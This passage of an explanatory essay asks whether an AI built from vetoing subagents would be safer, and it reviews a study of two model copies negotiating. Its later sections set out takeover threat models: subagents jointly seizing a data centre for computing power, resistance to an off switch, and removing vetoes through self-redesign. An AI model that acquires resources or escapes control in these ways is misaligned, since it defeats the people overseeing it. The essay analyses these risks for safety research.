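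Even that would not reveal an internal bargain, since a language model has learned from human writing and could refuse to swap because people in similar situations refuse. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests, as a possibility worth investigating, how real subagents might arise. If training made an AI imitate people whose preferences have gaps, and also strongly favoured parts that optimise for something, the AI might end up with several agent-like modules that in effect vote or trade over what it does.

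Researchers could test for subagents more directly in an AI than in a person, because they can copy the system and alter the copy. Suppose an AI refuses to swap mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom. If weakening one component made it willing to give up mushroom but not pepperoni, and weakening another had the opposite effect, that would be good evidence for two parts with separate vetoes. If every change affected both refusals equally, a general reluctance to trade would be the better explanation.

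### Two copies of a model at the table

Bargaining between language models is easier to observe when they do it openly. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model discuss moral and practical dilemmas. Each copy had a persona. For example, one wanted to keep costs down and the other wanted the best quality. The copies had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan, and another language model judged whether they had.

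Training cut the share of negotiations in which the copies failed to agree from about 9 per cent to about 3 per cent, and shortened the average successful negotiation from about 2.3 rounds to 1.9. The trained model's answers to conflicts beat the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of the comparisons that a separate judge could decide. A version trained on the same general objective without negotiation did worse than the original on conflicts, often giving answers that sounded principled but weren't practical.

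The training method explains much of the drop in failures. The model held eight negotiations over each dilemma. Each agreement scored from 0 to 5 for how well the final answer served a set of general values, and each failure scored 0. If seven negotiations ended in agreements worth 4 and one failed, the failure would be about 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average, and training would make the moves that led to it much less likely.

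This gives both copies a strong reason to agree, but it is not a participation constraint, because the score doesn't measure how well either persona did compared with having no deal. A persona that sacrificed everything it cared about could still earn a 5. In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess to the authorities voluntarily. If the client refuses, the confession stays confidential and the prisoner stays in prison. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quick agreement may be premature compromise and suggest measuring how well the results satisfy both sides.

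Failure to agree doesn't lead to inertia in this experiment either, because in the evaluation the model wrote a final answer whether or not the copies had agreed. The researchers also assigned the two personas, so the experiment shows that a language model can act out a negotiation between conflicting values, but it provides no evidence that the model settles its own conflicts this way when it answers a question by itself.

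### Would inertia make a powerful AI safer?

If a powerful AI were a unanimity committee, its reluctance to change things might protect people from it. The argument needs five premises:

- The AI consists of subagents with conflicting aims.
- Each subagent can veto any change.
- Every dangerous plan would make at least one subagent worse off.
- The AI does little harm when its subagents fail to agree.
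- The vetoes last.

One common reason for fearing powerful AI is that a capable agent will be coherent, a coherent agent will maximise expected utility, and a powerful enough maximiser will destroy whatever is in its way. The middle step fails if a committee can be coherent without maximising any single utility function. A reader of Wentworth's 2019 essay suggested that an AI might then be safe if just one subagent vetoed every plan that kept people from the off switch. The reply was that someone would still have to build a subagent that wanted people to be able to use the switch. This narrower proposal relies on one carefully designed veto, whereas the five premises are supposed to make the AI safe whatever its subagents want.

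There is little evidence for the premises about conflicting subagents and vetoes, and the results in *Utility Engineering* suggest that larger models come closer to having a single utility function. Another premise is that disagreement is harmless, which depends on what the AI is doing. An AI translating letters can safely stop, but if one running a hospital's power supply does nothing, people could die. The vetoes also may not last, because subagents that can make binding agreements or redesign the whole agent may have reason to remove them.

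The main objection is that dangerous plans don't always hurt a subagent. Computing power, money and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Subagents that disagree about everything else can therefore agree to acquire them.

Suppose an AI has ten subagents, which each get a utility of 1 from its present state. A user asks for a translation, which would raise one subagent's utility by 1 and lower each of the others' by 0.05, because it uses computing time they want. Those nine veto it. Now suppose the AI could seize a data centre and share the extra computing power equally, raising each subagent's utility to 2. All ten approve. The subagents might still agree to the translation if they compensate the nine who lose, but requiring unanimity would not stop the seizure. In the geometric picture of inertia,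 resources make the subagents' favourite directions lean the same way, which makes a change that benefits them all more likely, however many subagents there are.

The objection has limits, because subagents may distrust each other as well as want more. If one subagent would control the data centre and could use it to crowd out the others, they have a reason to refuse, just as Dziuda and Loeper's players refuse changes that would weaken their position later. This would protect people only until the subagents found a way to guarantee each subagent's share.

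Vetoes can also make the AI more cautious about plans that might fail. If a failed seizure would be worth 0 to every subagent, each would want at least a 50 per cent chance of success before giving up its present utility of 1. A single maximiser would apply the same test to one estimate of the odds, but subagents with different estimates would go ahead only if the most pessimistic of them thought the plan had at least an even chance. A very capable AI might still have such good odds that even its most pessimistic subagent would approve.
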